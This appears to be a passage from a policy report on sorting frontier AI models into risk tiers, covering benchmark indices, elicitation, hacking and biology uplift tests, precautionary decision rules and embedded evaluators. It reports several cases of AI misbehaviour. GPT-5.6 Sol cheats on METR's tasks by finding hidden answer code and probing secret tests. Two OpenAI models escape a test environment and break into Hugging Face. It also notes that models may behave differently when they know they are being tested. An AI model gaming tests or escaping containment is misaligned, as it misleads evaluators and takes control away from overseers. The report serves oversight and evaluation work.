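| Index (total − 5.25) | | | 1.27 | | 0.91 |

Model A would count as having high-impact capabilities and Model B would not, although B did better on two of the four benchmarks.

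Once the four benchmarks were on a common scale, their weights were almost equal, so a plain average would have ranked the models in much the same way. Removing any one benchmark left about 96% of the pairs of models in the same order.

The choice of reference model matters much more. In the paper's table, 9 of the 33 models match or exceed GPT-4o, but only 2 match or exceed OpenAI's o1-preview. A model close to the threshold can also be misclassified by chance. Mistral Large came just below GPT-4o, with an index of 0.94, and an extra 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond would have closed the gap.

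### What one dimension says about release generations

In the trial with 33 models, the first component accounted for 69% of the variation in scores, the second for 18% and the third for 6%. Other studies show a similar pattern. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that the first component explained 79% of the variation among 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, using a public leaderboard from July 2026. (The same model at two reasoning settings counts as two configurations.) *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks, using a related method, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks.

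The lowest figure, about half, comes from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which uses a wider range of tasks, including video and computer use. The share therefore depends a good deal on which benchmarks an analyst includes. It also depends on the models in the sample. Epoch AI notes in a separate analysis that general capability rises with training compute and release date, so a sample that runs from old, weak models to new, strong ones will make almost any two benchmarks look related.

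These results are the best statistical support for sorting by release generation. If a single number describes most of the differences between models and rises over time, a regulator should be able to infer a lot about what a model can do from its release date. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half the variation (R² = 0.505) in the main factor, which is closely related to the first component. That is a strong relationship for something so easy to look up, but it leaves about half the variation unexplained.

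Zhu then removed the time trend from every benchmark and repeated the analysis. The main factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of the drop is very uncertain (its 95% interval includes zero), but a dominant factor remained. Models released at the same time still differed in general ability, and a rule that treats a whole generation alike does not account for those differences.

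Models of equal general ability can also have different strengths. The second component in the Epoch AI analysis mostly separated Anthropic's Claude models, which were good at carrying out long tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, from the rest. Epoch considers two explanations for why one dimension nevertheless dominates, and both would produce much the same benchmark scores. A single underlying ability may improve everything at once, or developers may be improving many unrelated skills at the same time because customers want them all.

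The two explanations have different consequences for risk tiers. If models have a single underlying ability, a new generation would be better at hacking and virology even if nobody had trained it for either. If developers have to invest in each skill separately, one model in a generation might be excellent at hacking while its rival is mediocre, and neither the release date nor a general index would show the difference. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as weak evidence for separate skills. The point is unsettled, but if skills are separate, a regulator who assumed a single ability would sometimes put the same safeguards on models with very different dangers.

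### When scores reach the ceiling

An index stops separating models once they get nearly every question right. Hobbhahn and colleagues suspected in 2025 that HumanEval had reached that point and that MMLU-Pro was close to it. In their table, OpenAI's o3-mini, which is far from the strongest model today, scored 97% on HumanEval and 95% on MATH-level-5.

A perfect score on all four benchmarks gives an index of only 4.90. Suppose one new model gets invented scores of 88%, 90%, 98% and 97%, for an index of 4.16, and another gets 90%, 94%, 99% and 98%, for an index of 4.38. That gap is about a tenth of the gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini, and it would be just as small if only the second model could run a cyberattack. Some of the remaining errors may also come from wrong answers in the answer key, in which case the ranking at the top partly reflects those mistakes.

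The paper proposes removing saturated benchmarks, which it defines as those where the three most capable models score within one percentage point of the ceiling. This rule is too lenient. The three best HumanEval scores in the paper's table are 97%, 95% and 94%, so HumanEval would stay unless the regulator used its discretion to lower the ceiling. Zhu cites a study by Akhtar and colleagues that found nearly half of 60 benchmarks saturated, with older ones worse affected.

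The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, so it can compare models released so far apart that no single benchmark could usefully measure both. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models that have taken several of them, and a model gets more credit for doing well on the harder ones. The index still reduces each model's capabilities to one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, acknowledges that this is a simplification, since one model may be better at coding while another is better at understanding images.

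### Why a general index cannot settle a dangerous-capability tier

Even an unsaturated index would not measure whether a model can help make a weapon. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six common benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. On average, about 93% of the relevant questions concerned made-up facts or unreliable performance. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or do AI research on its own. The study left out coding benchmarks, so it provides little evidence about hacking, but it shows that the usual tests measure little of the danger that the stricter tiers are meant to address.

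In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren (2025) argues that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk, and that a model behind the frontier may still help with a cyberattack or nuclear attack. He therefore proposes two triggers, one for general capability and one for specific harms. Evaluators would run the expensive safety tests only on models that meet a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk fields. Like a compute filter, this approach could miss a dangerous specialised model.

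### Rule-out tests and elicitation

The easiest way to check for a dangerous capability is a rule-out test, which can show that a model is below a threshold but not that it is above it. For example, a tester might ask a model a few hundred questions about growing viruses. If the model gets the basics wrong, it probably can't guide a novice through the whole process, and the tester can stop there. If it gets them right, it might still fail at the later steps, so the tester needs harder tests.

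Hobbhahn and colleagues use the same logic for general capability. They would exempt any model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, then any that scores below 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5, though they call these figures illustrative. Only the remaining models would take the full set of tests.

A rule-out test works only if the model has had a fair chance to show its ability. In one trial, DeepSeek-R1 scored 50% on MMLU-Pro and ranked 31st of 33 models, below models from two years earlier. According to the paper, it kept running out of tokens before giving an answer. Under the paper's rule, it would have been exempt at the first step because of a test setting. Principal component analysis (PCA) cannot correct for this kind of error. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that PCA assumes there are no measurement errors, so it treats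 a faulty test run as a real lack of ability.

Elicitation is the effort put into getting a model's best performance. Testers can improve the prompts, give the model better tools, let it work for longer or train it further on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of giving models more time. The researchers, most of them at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, including two for hacking. On the other five, they allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual budget. They also let the models summarise their earlier work when they ran out of space, and submit new answers repeatedly.

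The larger budgets substantially improved results in hacking, advanced mathematics and command-line tasks. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore underestimate new models more than old ones, and a regulator who reuses last year's settings may underestimate progress. Results on other benchmarks improved less, so no single budget suits every test.

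McFadyen and colleagues ran each of the five non-hacking benchmarks with and without telling the model whether its answers were right. The more realistic version depends on the threat. A model used for hacking usually gets immediate feedback on whether it has broken into a machine, but someone growing cells may wait days to learn that the model's advice was wrong.

### Why a test result is a lower bound

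A model that completes a task without cheating can do at least that much, but when a model fails, the tester knows only that it failed with those prompts, tools and budget. Someone else may later find a better method, and an attacker who steals the model can train it further. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple, general methods and describe their results as a lower bound on what such methods can achieve. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that someone is testing them, so a poor result does not always mean a lack of ability.

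A test result is a lower bound on a model's capability, with two important exceptions. First, a model can score too high if it cheats or if the test questions were in its training data, which Prandi and colleagues describe as a known problem with public benchmarks. Second, the result is a lower bound only for the task in the test. A simulated network may be much easier to break into than a real one, so a model that always succeeds in the simulation may still fail outside it, and more elicitation does not close that gap.

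### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from mapping the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the results for an Anthropic model announced in April 2026. The testers gave the model access to the network, told it to attack and allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

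Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The average was still rising when Mythos Preview reached the token limit, so AISI expects that it would have done better with a higher limit.

The network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no defenders, lacked common defensive tools, and carried no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone has given it access to the network, but that the test can't show whether it could attack well-defended ones. The result would therefore not establish whether the model had reached a threshold for attacking "hardened" systems, such as OpenAI's Critical level for hacking.

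A few weeks later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of the same model, a version saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had never completed Cooling Tower, although it got stuck in an ordinary office part of the network rather than in the industrial controls the test was about.

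AISI also uses a set of shorter hacking tasks, each limited to 2.5 million tokens. AISI acknowledges that this limit makes models look weaker than they are, but keeps it to compare new models with old ones. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks every time. Tests of dangerous capability can therefore become too easy too, and their results then show only the minimum a model can do.

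### How much ten attempts can show

One legitimate success proves that Mythos Preview can take over the network, but ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often it would succeed. If each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, 3 successes in 10 attempts give a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%. A model with a 7% success rate would succeed 3 or more times in only about one in 40 such tests, and a model with a 65% success rate would succeed 3 or fewer times about as rarely.

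The newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, which gives an interval from about 26% to 88% that overlaps widely with the first interval. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would split 9 successes in 20 attempts at least as unevenly as 6 and 3 about 37% of the time. The results on The Last Ones therefore do not establish that the newer version is better, though the completion of Cooling Tower is some further evidence that it is.

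Complete failure is harder to interpret than success, and it matters more for a tier, because it is the usual reason for deciding that a model does not need stricter safeguards. The probability of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest success rate that is still plausible at one-sided 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A model that fails all ten attempts at a task could still have a true success rate of about 26%.

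| Attempts, all failures | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Evaluators rarely run 299 attempts at a task that takes up to 100 million tokens each time. But low success rates matter, because attackers can try again. A model with a 7% chance of breaking into each of 20 similar networks would get into at least one about three times in four, if the attempts were independent and nobody stopped the attacker after the first few. A threshold for hacking should therefore state how many attempts the imagined attacker gets.

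A run of successes is as informative as an equally long run of failures. A model that succeeds in all ten attempts has a true success rate of at least 74%, at the same level of confidence. These calculations don't account for differences between the simulation and a real network, and more attempts at the same simulation would not reveal them.

### Comparing people with and without a model

To measure uplift, evaluators randomly split volunteers into two groups, give one group the model and the other only the baseline tools, and compare how many in each group finish the task.

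*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped BSL-2 laboratory on tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to choose their own methods and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the separate programs that normally block dangerous answers.

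The main outcome was how many people completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with the models did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the success rate with the models to the rate without them was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is consistent with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

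So few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. By a standard approximation, it would have needed about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. The headline figures therefore don't prove that the models were useless.

The other results suggest a small benefit from the models. In the model group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with the models also got further through most of the procedures. For 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, a higher share of the model group reached that stage. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand, and estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range for that figure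 was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may not have helped.

The trial makes it implausible that the models of mid-2025 had a very large effect, such as a tenfold increase, for novices in these conditions. It does not rule out an effect that large for the models of late 2026, or for experts using the older ones. Many volunteers also had trouble getting good answers from the models, which gave step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly step. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Someone with more practice, more time or a better model might have done better.

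The trial is still a reasonable test despite these problems, because OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns help to novices, and a novice who can't get a good answer from a model has not received much help. A model's score on a biology quiz would not show whether novices can get good answers from it. But an eight-week trial with over 150 people takes longer than the gap between many releases, so evaluators will often have to judge a new model by combining a trial of an old one with quicker tests of how much the new one has improved.

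### Experts and outside evaluators

Fixed tests contain only tasks that somebody thought of in advance, so Vanschoren considers red-teaming indispensable. Specialists try to get dangerous help or behaviour from a model in any way they can. A virologist can spot an answer that looks right to a computer scientist but would fail in the laboratory, and can ask the follow-up question that fixes it. Red-teaming results are harder to compare between models because they depend on who the experts were and how long they had.

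Outside evaluators can repeat a developer's tests or add their own. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR uses a set of software tasks to measure a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A long time horizon matters for thresholds on AI research because a model that can complete days of work by itself could take over much of a researcher's job.

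GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it found hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it hid code in its early submissions to discover what the secret tests would check. METR's estimate of the model's capability depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
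|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given, and beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Under a hypothetical policy threshold of 50 hours, the standard method would put the model below the threshold and the other two would put it above. None of the three is satisfactory. Counting cheating as failure can make a model look too weak, because it might have been able to solve the task properly. Counting it as success credits the model with days of research work when it has only found a flaw in the test. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which matter most at this level. The cheating is also evidence of a different capability, since finding weaknesses in a test system is a form of hacking.

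METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI rated the model below High. METR had set out to measure one particular capability but ended up relying partly on what one would expect of a model released at that time. That is reasonable when a test fails, but this approach is least likely to catch a model that departs sharply from the trend.

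METR had more access than most outsiders get. OpenAI gave it a version of the model with fewer restrictions and let it read the model's unedited reasoning. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post before publication. METR reports that this review did not change any of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on private information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

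## Assigning the tier when the tests do not settle it

When tests leave a model's tier in doubt, as METR's did for GPT-5.6 Sol, the developer usually decides which duties apply, before release and with whatever evidence it has by then. It may put expensive safeguards on a harmless model, or release a dangerous one without them. The second mistake can do far more harm than the first, so it can make sense to choose the higher tier even for a model that probably doesn't belong there.

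### When precaution is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the model belongs in the higher tier. Let H be the harm that the higher tier's safeguards would avert if it does, and C the cost of those safeguards, including delays and the harmless requests they block. The precautionary decision rule is to choose the higher tier when

p × H > C

The break-even probability is C/H. Suppose a model might be able to help novices grow a dangerous virus. In this invented example, the safeguards would cost $50 million (C). If the model has the ability, they would avert $600 million of expected harm (H), which already allows for the chance that nobody attempts an attack. The break-even probability is then 50/600, or about 8.3%.

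Before testing, the company puts the probability at 10%. It then gives the model a rule-out test, a set of hard questions about growing viruses. Of the models that have the ability, 90% would do well on the test, but so would 30% of those that lack it. If this model does well, the probability rises to

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 25%

If the model scores badly, the probability that it is dangerous falls to about 1.6%. If it scores well, it is still probably not dangerous, since the probability is only 25%. But the company should apply the safeguards in that case, because they would avert $150 million of expected harm at a cost of $50 million.

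Laws and company policies rarely require this calculation and instead put the burden of proof on one side. In the table, if the developer has to show that the model is safe, it must apply the safeguards unless the probability is below 5%. If someone has to show that the model is dangerous, it stays in the lower tier unless the probability is above 95%.

| Probability of danger | Expected harm averted | Decision rule | Developer must show safety | Someone must show danger |
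|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | $9 million | Lower tier | Lower tier | Lower tier |
| 6% | $36 million | Lower tier | Higher tier | Lower tier |
| 25% | $150 million | Higher tier | Higher tier | Lower tier |
| 75% | $450 million | Higher tier | Higher tier | Lower tier |
| 97% | $582 million | Higher tier | Higher tier | Higher tier |

Requiring proof of safety gives the wrong answer only when the probability is between 5% and 8.3%, and wastes at most $20 million. Requiring proof of danger gives the wrong answer from 8.3% to 95%, and just below 95% it gives up a net benefit of about $520 million. If the safeguards would avert only $60 million in harm, the break-even probability would be 83%, and requiring proof of danger would be the better choice. Whoever sets the burden of proof is therefore implicitly judging how large the harm is compared with the cost of the safeguards.

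That judgement is the weakest part of the calculation. Two careful people can differ a hundredfold about H, and they would then disagree about the tier even if they agreed about every test result. It helps to settle the break-even probability when writing the threshold, before a particular model's release date depends on it.

Release generation affects the starting probability. If the previous generation came close to the threshold, the company might start at 50% instead of 10%. If the new model then did badly on the same test, the chance that it is dangerous would be 12.5%, which is still above break-even. As each generation gets closer to a threshold, a developer needs more evidence to classify a new model as below it.

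### Safeguards before proof in biology

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model that Anthropic released under its ASL-3 safeguards. These are meant to stop people with basic technical training from getting significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to make the model hard to steal. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, and was stronger at tasks about acquiring a virus. Some outside testers reported that it performed unlike any model they had tested. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3, but had not established that it did.

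After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to apply safeguards to its next, most advanced model whether or not tests showed they were needed. It wanted to have the safeguards ready early and to get practice in running them. Both reasons lower the cost in the decision rule. If the company in the invented example would soon have to spend $30 million of the $50 million on its next model anyway, the extra cost of acting now is $20 million, and the break-even probability drops to 3.3%.

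Anthropic's policy at the time required the higher standard for a model unless the company had determined that it was sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic described applying ASL-3 to Opus 4 as erring on the side of caution, which the policy allowed. On a plain reading, the policy required it, because Anthropic had not made that determination. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how reaching ASL-3 differed from being treated as if the model had reached it. The safeguards were the same, but in the second case Anthropic could remove them if further tests cleared the model.

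Claude Sonnet 4 belonged to the same generation, but its results improved more modestly and did not approach the ASL-3 threshold, so Anthropic kept it under the older standard. Anthropic therefore treated the generation as a reason to prepare, but used the tests to decide which model got the safeguards.

Two months later OpenAI had to make a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. In its *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI reported no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High in biology as a precaution. In June 2025, as its models approached the threshold, the company had already set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and more work with outside experts, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*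 (2026).

Later evidence has not settled whether models of that period could give novices much help, because the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to distinguish no effect from a doubling of the success rate. Someone who demanded proof of danger could cite the trial to argue that both models should have stayed in the lower tier. Under the precautionary rule, the same result would still justify the safeguards if the potential harm was large enough.

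### From doubt to demonstration in hacking

In late 2025, before any model had reached the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI announced that it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach it. That is close to sorting by release generation, because the same assumption applies to every new model until test results overturn it. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, became the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) presents the rating as a precaution.

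The rating started a dispute about the duties that came with it. OpenAI's policy called for safeguards against misalignment, in which a model deceives its developers or works against their intentions, when the company used a High model heavily in its own research. Safety experts claimed in February that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). OpenAI replied that the duty applied only when strong hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods, and that the model had not demonstrated such autonomy.

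OpenAI thus did not require proof of hacking ability to rate the model High, but wanted a demonstration of autonomy before adding the misalignment safeguards. Its policy may have allowed these different standards of proof, and the two abilities are different. But if misaligned behaviour by a model skilled at hacking could do great harm, then under the precautionary rule OpenAI should also ask whether it can rule out autonomy.

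The question became more urgent in July, when two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had made the February complaint, told Nolan that the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy. The incident doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had it, but it does show that a company may have only a few months, about five in this case, between deciding that an ability is unproven and seeing it in use.

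Several experts also thought the attack met the definition of Critical, under which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnson agreed, but pointed out that the definition covers exploits "of all severity levels", and that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been serious enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating. On 7 August it stated that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. On 1 September it called Astra, which had played no part in the attack, its first Critical model. In neither statement did OpenAI explain how it had ruled out Critical for the unreleased model. Johnson's point about severity might justify calling that level unproven, but it is a poor reason to rule it out.

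OpenAI was more cautious with Astra. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal evaluations and the views of experts. It paused some of its internal work with the model without waiting for certainty. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. The company confirmed the rating on 1 September.

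The evidence was much stronger by then. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Some of those flaws might have been in the training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra also used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it found new flaws in a hardened browser and built an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

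These results come close to proof of a dangerous capability, but OpenAI still had to use judgement to call it Critical. One part of the definition refers to "many" hardened critical systems and to work without human intervention. A browser and an operating system are important targets, but they are only two, and OpenAI does not say in its post how much the experts helped. The browser attack better fits the other part, which covers novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal. Astra's later success on the hardest simulated network at Britain's AI Security Institute supports the rating.

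A refusal also leaves doubt about whether the model could have done the task, and the way testers count it affects the model's score. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that when Astra refused a task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success. Suppose a model solves 60 tasks out of 100, fails 25 and refuses 15. Its score is 60% if refusals count as failures, 71% if testers leave them out, and 75% if they count as successes. Counting refusals as successes assumes the model could have done every task it refused, so it may overstate capability. Overstating capability is the safer error when the score decides a tier, because an attacker may find a way around the refusals.

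### Claude Opus 5.5 and how often doubt decides

In September 2026, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5 at CB-1, its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not at CB-2, its threshold for novel ones. This decision differs most from the other four because the hard question is whether Anthropic was right to stop at the lower threshold. If the burden of proof is on showing that a model is safe, the finding that it has not reached CB-2 needs more evidence than the finding that it has reached CB-1. That evidence is also harder to get, because no responsible tester would have an expert build a new weapon with the model's help to see whether it works. Testers have to rely on partial tasks and expert opinion, and it is too early to tell whether Anthropic's judgement was right.

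Anthropic raised the tier for Claude Opus 4 on doubt alone, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI also placed the first restrictions on Astra because of doubt, and did not have strong direct evidence until it made the rating final. Five decisions are too few for a reliable rate. In three of them, a company was also applying a new level for the first time, when testers have the least experience with models near the threshold.

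Still, given this record, people should not assume that a model rated High has shown it can do what the definition describes. Anyone who counts High ratings to measure how fast dangerous abilities are spreading will include some models that never had them. The count will also depend on the quality of the tests, because a company with poor tests can rule out the High level for fewer of its models.

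When developers often assign the higher tier as a precaution, sorting by capability also becomes more like sorting by generation. If tests cannot rule out the higher tier for the newest flagship models, each one is placed there more or less because it is new. The two methods still give different results when tests can rule out the higher tier for a weaker model from the same release, as they did for Sonnet 4.

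### Why the developer is an awkward judge

Developers run most of the tests, interpret the results and assign the tier. They also bear much of the burden of a high rating. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It also warned that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Customers who lose a long piece of work that way may go to a competitor.

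Under the decision rule, even an honest company can be biased toward the lower tier if it bears only part of the harm. In the invented example, society breaks even at an 8.3% chance of danger. Suppose the developer pays the full $50 million for the safeguards but would bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost business. The safeguards would then avert $60 million of its own losses, so it would break even at 83%. At a 25% chance of danger, it would choose the lower tier without distorting any test results.

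The five decisions fit this prediction only partly, since both companies raised tiers when they were unsure, at their own expense. They may care about the harm for its own sake, or expect to bear more than a tenth of it. A high rating can also help sell a security product, because it advertises what the model can do. The unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack illustrates the problem better, since a Critical rating would have obliged OpenAI to halt the model's development.

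A good argument for letting developers make the first assessment is that they hold much of the technical expertise, as Ziosi and colleagues note in their account of California's SB 53. But trusting them works only if the people who check their claims can see the evidence behind a rating. For some time, outside testers mostly examined a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours but could not check the final version of OpenAI's fix.

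### Assessors inside OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work with the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessment of safety controls. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for each organisation at length.

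| Assessor | What it examines | How it bears on the tier decision |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether anyone could detect it | Could inform a rating for loss of control |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing what happens inside the model | Mainly helps OpenAI's researchers fix problems |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Could inform a rating for loss of control |
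| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | A planned second stage would cover how test results inform release decisions |

None of the four is responsible for deciding whether a model is High or Critical in biology or hacking, or for checking OpenAI's decision. thezvi makes the broader criticism that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce's second stage, which would last about eight weeks in early 2027, would come closest. Transluce could then compare a test result with the release decision that followed, although a release decision is not a rating.

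This gap partly reflects what evaluators consider urgent. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that developers start with monitoring of AI agents inside the company, security controls and permissions on those agents, and model alignment. These priorities are sensible after an attack that began inside a developer, but they do not include capability ratings. An outsider could find good monitoring at a company that had put its most dangerous model in the wrong tier.

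### Objections on access and independence

Critics object that assessors have far less access than employees. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two assessors seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else. This matters for a tier decision because an engineer who thought a rating was too low might never get onto the approved list.

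OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It adds that assessors may ask to speak to other employees and can request formal statements from the company about things they learn informally. Under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Three former OpenAI safety researchers still argue that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. Apollo's right to report a refusal makes hiding something more embarrassing for OpenAI, but it does not help if nobody tells Apollo what to ask about.

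Time is as scarce as access. Apollo has six people for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. GovAI recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than people. To check a rating properly, an assessor would need enough time to repeat some of the tests with better elicitation.

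Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, also objects that the company often approves members of the research teams. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out what independence would require. Developers should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business dealings with them, payment should not depend on the findings, and evaluators should keep full editorial control. The letter also calls on developers to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements.

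Having four assessors gives some reassurance on the last point, because OpenAI could not easily persuade all of them to give the same favourable account. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential. These terms are better than those METR accepted in June, when OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post.

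Goodfire's role is less independent. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi compares the work to a contract for OpenAI. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal counts in its favour, but helping a developer improve its models does not check how the developer rates them.

### Auditors, courts and regulators

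An auditor could check the tier decision more directly. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that independent auditors verify a developer's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. An auditor could examine the evidence for a claim such as "This model is below Critical", choose different tests, and report that the company's policy required a higher rating.

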